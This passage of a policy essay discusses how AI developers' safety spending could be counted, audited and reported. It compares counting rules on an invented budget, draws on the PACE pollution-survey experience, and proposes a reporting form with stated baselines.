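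In Gan's model, giving more of customers' compute to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the starting probability he assumes. His calculation is useful for comparing policies, but it can't measure risk the way a chimney gauge measures pollution.

The cost of a cleaner factory process is uncertain, but its effect on pollution is often known, whereas both the cost and the effect of embedded safety work can be uncertain. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the analogy, since even a perfect account of spending wouldn't show whether the money had made AI any safer.

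### The cost of waiting

A developer can also reduce risk by waiting. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

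Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its training by August.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the cost of a delay is revenue that arrives later or goes to a competitor, not a bill the developer pays, so it would not appear in a report of safety spending.

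Delaying a training run could distort the report. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety. If it postpones a training run and leaves 20 units idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 7.5 percent, although the developer is doing no more safety research than before. The increase doesn't measure the cost of the delay.

A delay also has to be measured against a baseline. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the true delay was shorter than six weeks, possibly zero. Another commenter replied that a false public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. That is some reason to believe the announcement, but it doesn't show when the training would otherwise have started.

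### Should developers report embedded work?

The best argument for reporting embedded work is that leaving it out rewards companies for choosing add-on controls. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on keeping dangerous biology out of its training data, and another spends $10 million on a filter that blocks answers about it. If only separate controls count, the first developer reports none of its $10 million. A company that wanted a good safety figure would then have a reason to choose the filter even if cleaning the data worked better. The loss in safety could be significant, since a fairly small amount of embedded work greatly reduced how often InstructGPT made things up.

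Laws that apply only to AI models above a certain cost or amount of compute can create a similar problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that the accounting rules should not discourage responsible risk mitigation. A developer just below a threshold might skip some safety training if the compute for it would push the model over. But the paper also calls for rules that leave little room for gaming, and an exemption for safety training would give companies a reason to describe more of their training as safety training.

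The main argument against reporting embedded work is the risk that people will relabel other work as safety work. Ren and colleagues describe how this already happens in research. People tend to treat a paper as safety work if it comes from a safety team, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from safety funders. People can relabel work without lying, because a project that serves two purposes can be accurately described by either one.

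The choice can extend to almost everything a company does. *The Checklist*, an essay about what Anthropic would need to do to succeed at AI safety, argues that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. This is plausible, since researchers can't study the dangers of an advanced model without having one. But a developer that accepted this argument and applied PACE's purpose test to itself could sincerely report its largest training run as safety spending.

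Plants had much less reason to exaggerate their answers than AI developers would. The law kept each plant's PACE return confidential, and the engineers who visited plants in 2005 found no sign of deliberate misreporting. An AI developer would be publishing its figure to customers, recruits and legislators, who might all view it more favorably if the figure were higher. Dean and Larsen include misclassified capabilities work among the ways of cheating that worry them most, and they warn that it can happen without explicit deception.

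The case against counting mixed projects as safety work is strongest when a company gains something by calling work safety, such as permission to use more compute. It then seems right to count these projects as capabilities work, as Dean and Larsen do. When the aim is only to learn how much a company does for safety, counting them as zero safety work is also an error, and probably a large one.

Auditors could at least make relabeling harder. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that a company has classed as non-capabilities work. A company could do the same for its embedded projects and describe the training run it would have carried out for each if it had no safety concerns. Outside experts might not be able to price that alternative, but they could often tell whether the company would have chosen it.

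## One AI developer's budget under different counting rules

Some counting rules depend heavily on the cost of the model a company would otherwise have built, while others ignore it. To compare the rules, suppose an AI developer spends $1,000 million in a year on building and running its models, including $200 million on projects with some safety aim. All figures in this budget are invented.

| Project | Total cost | Needed anyway | Extra cost for safety |
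|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Pre-release testing | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Preference training | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Data filtering | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Interpretability research | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Total | $200 million | $92 million | $108 million |

"Needed anyway" is the baseline: what the company would have spent on the same kind of work just to make its model useful.

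| Counting rule | Amount counted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate controls only | $60 million | 6.0% |
| Incremental cost, leaving out research | $83 million | 8.3% |
| All or nothing, preference training mainly for usefulness | $85 million | 8.5% |
| Incremental cost | $108 million | 10.8% |
| All or nothing, preference training mainly for safety | $185 million | 18.5% |
| Every project with any safety aim | $200 million | 20.0% |

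The highest share is more than three times the lowest, although the company does the same work in every row. Under the all-or-nothing rule, which counts a project in full if its primary purpose is safety, the share changes by ten percentage points depending on whether preference training counts as safety. That is more than the company spends on filters, monitoring, testing and interpretability combined.

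If an auditor knew nothing about the baselines for preference training and data filtering, the incremental cost of safety could be anywhere from $85 million to $200 million. Most of that range comes from preference training, where each $10 million of error in the baseline changes safety's share by one percentage point. Even if the data filtering baseline were completely wrong, the share would stay between 10.5 and 12 percent. An auditor with limited time should probably focus on the preference training baseline.

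These differences would matter if a law depended on the figure. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. If a regulator similarly required developers to devote at least 10 percent of spending to safety, this developer would pass under the incremental cost rule but fail if only separate controls counted. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the result would depend on how it described its preference training.

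### What an auditor could check

An auditor could check most of the $200 million against records. Contractors who rank a model's answers send invoices, employees have salaries and sometimes timesheets, and computing jobs leave logs. But none of these records shows that the company would have spent $92 million anyway.

Compute is probably the easiest part of the budget to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record each research job's owner, time, chip type, code and data. It would also link each monitoring job to the jobs it monitors. Since developers use several kinds of chips, they would have to convert chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

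With those links, an auditor could roughly estimate the cost of monitoring, much as the engineers in the PACE pretest estimated the price of a scrubber. At the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI, $40 million would pay for monitoring about $200 million of computing. If the log contained only $100 million of monitored jobs, the auditor would expect monitoring to have cost about $20 million and could ask what the rest of the $40 million had paid for.

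A log could also settle disputes about promises. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had at the time, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept the promise. Outsiders had to rely on these sources because they had no log to check. The 20 percent was also a share of a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's compute had since tripled, keeping the promise in full would have taken less than 7 percent of the new total.

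The total can also be uncertain, because other companies sell products that run on AI developers' models, and the compute for those products could be counted as theirs or the developer's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic paid for this compute, while OpenAI did not before 2026, and counting it differently could change estimates of the two companies' compute by around 10 to 25 percent. If the invented developer added $250 million of this compute to its total, its incremental share would fall from 10.8 to 8.6 percent.

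Outsiders can check very little of this today. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and that their disclosures about compute had major gaps.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out work that helps both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. Under the same rule, the invented developer could count only testing and interpretability, which come to $45 million, or 4.5 percent of its budget. (The table's 6 percent for separate controls matches Anthropic's figure by coincidence.) Anthropic's figure also depends on the total it uses. Safety's share was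 about 12 percent when the company counted only the research and development work done by AI.

A compute log also leaves out salaries. If salaries make up $20 million of the interpretability budget, the log covers only the other $5 million. A developer could fill the gap with timesheets or with a sample of work tasks. Anthropic took such a sample to measure how much of its research was being done by AI. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. A developer could instead sort the tasks by safety aim, which would include people who work on safety only part of the time. A task can take ten minutes or a month, so the developer would also need to estimate the hours.

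Staff time may also become a worse measure of effort. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI agents take over a safety project from ten researchers, the project's staff time falls almost to zero, though the amount of safety work may grow.

The baseline for preference training is harder to check, but records can narrow it down. Suppose an auditor confirmed that the contractors ranked answers to a million requests, 200,000 of them dangerous. If every ranking cost the same, a fifth of the $100 million went to rankings about dangerous requests, which would support the $80 million baseline. But a company with no safety concerns would probably still have paid for some of those 200,000, because few businesses want a chatbot that helps their customers make weapons. And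 some of the other 800,000 rankings may have made the model more honest, which is arguably a safety benefit. The count is useful evidence, but somebody still has to estimate what the company would have spent without safety concerns.

Motive is even harder to establish. A memo written before the project is better evidence than an explanation written afterward, but a company that expects an audit can write its memos with the auditor in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving outside auditors secure access to information that companies don't publish, so that companies aren't "grading their own homework". Such access would help auditors check invoices, logs and memos, but it would help less with the baseline, because the company has no records of a model it never built.

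### A reporting form for AI developers

A better questionnaire could draw on the PACE forms, but it would have far fewer respondents, since only about a dozen companies had published safety policies when METR counted them. The accuracy of each answer would therefore matter more. If twelve developers of similar size each misjudged their safety spending by 50 percent in either direction, and the errors were unrelated, their combined total would typically be wrong by about 14 percent, far more than a total for thousands of plants. Readers would also want figures for each company, where errors can't cancel out. But with only a dozen respondents, someone could phone each company about any strange answers.

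The invented developer would report separate controls ($60 million) and embedded work ($140 million) on different lines, with the $25 million of interpretability research on its own line. This avoids the problem with the 1999 survey, which combined amounts that nobody could separate afterward. A reader who distrusts every baseline could still use the $60 million, and one who wants to exclude research could subtract it.

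This takes the developer fairly little work, because it only has to assign each project to a line once. Simple mistakes are also easy to catch. In the PACE pilot, Becker and Shadbegian found that 14.6 percent of plants that gave a total for operating costs had left out a component or entered components that didn't add up to the total. Automated checks fixed most of these errors, and an online form could flag them before the respondent submits it.

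Under a stated-baseline rule, the developer would report each embedded project's total cost, the amount it would have spent anyway and the difference, with a short description of what it would have done instead. For preference training, the amounts are $100 million, $80 million and $20 million. Because it has to describe the alternative, the developer could not report the whole $100 million as an extra cost without explanation, and a reader who thinks $80 million is too high could substitute another figure.

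The form should also include the total cost because the baseline can change. Suppose customers start to insist on safer models, and the developer can't sell any model without all $100 million of preference training. The incremental share then falls from 10.8 to 8.8 percent, although the company trains its model in the same way. With the total cost on the form, readers could see that the work had continued.

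The baseline is the most expensive item for the developer, because engineers have to describe and price something the company didn't do. One way to test the estimate is to train a small model on only the usefulness rankings and check whether it is as useful as one trained on all the rankings. At one-hundredth of the scale, this might cost about $0.8 million, but the result might not hold for the full-sized model. It would be reasonable to require a baseline only for projects above, say, $10 million, and to ask for it when the company plans the project, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from memory. The descriptions could reveal training methods to competitors, so it may be better if only the auditor reads them.

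Without lists of what to include and exclude, one developer might count its lobbying for AI regulation as safety work while another leaves out the pay of the contractors who rank answers. PACE's designers added such lists after the pilot. An AI survey form could include contractors, testing, and the share of engineers' time that goes to safety, and exclude lobbying and publicity. It should also include small computing jobs. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which makes sense for limiting capabilities research, but doing the same in a safety survey would leave out much of what safety researchers do.

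The lists take time to read and can never be complete, so the developer would still need someone to call about a method that nobody had thought of when the form was written.

Nobody could tell zero spending from unknown spending in the 1999 PACE data, even though the form had a box for unavailable figures. Under the *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines*, a plant ticked a box if it had spent less than $500 on an item, and otherwise estimated any cost it couldn't look up, so a blank could only mean a missing answer. An AI form could do the same and also accept a range, such as $10 million to $30 million for the extra cost of preference training. The developer would have to spend time estimating costs it would rather skip, but a range takes less work than a precise figure.

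Penalties could make it harder to get an accurate baseline. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their compute figures in the safety frameworks they file under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and eventually in financial disclosures, where companies can be held liable for false figures. Liability seems right for figures taken from invoices and logs. But a baseline is an estimate, and liability might lead a cautious legal department to choose the figure that is easiest to defend, even if the engineers think another one is more accurate. Penalizing a developer for hiding how it made an estimate seems fairer than penalizing it for an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

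If the invented developer reported 8.5 percent one year and 18.5 percent the next, readers would think it had more than doubled its safety work, when it might only have reclassified preference training. Fixed definitions prevent this, but AI methods change quickly, so the categories could be out of date within a few years. When a definition has to change, developers could report under both the old and the new one for a year. This would mean extra work that year, but a similar overlap would have helped PACE users in 1999.

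Before anyone relies on the figures, a few developers should test the form by completing it and having outside engineers estimate the same costs. The trial should focus on projects such as preference training, because the PACE pretest checked almost none of the process changes that plants found hardest to report. Two teams could also estimate the cost of the same baseline without seeing each other's work or the developer's answer. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work that reasonable experts would apply in largely the same way, and comparing the teams' estimates would directly test whether experts can agree that closely on a baseline.

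This would take more of a developer's time than the rest of the form, and the developer would have to give outsiders access to some of its most closely guarded work. But a trial needs only a few volunteers, and it could show how far to trust everyone else's answers. If one team put the baseline for preference training at $80 million and the other at $50 million, the invented developer's safety share would be between 10.8 and 13.8 percent, and the developer should publish that range instead of a single figure.
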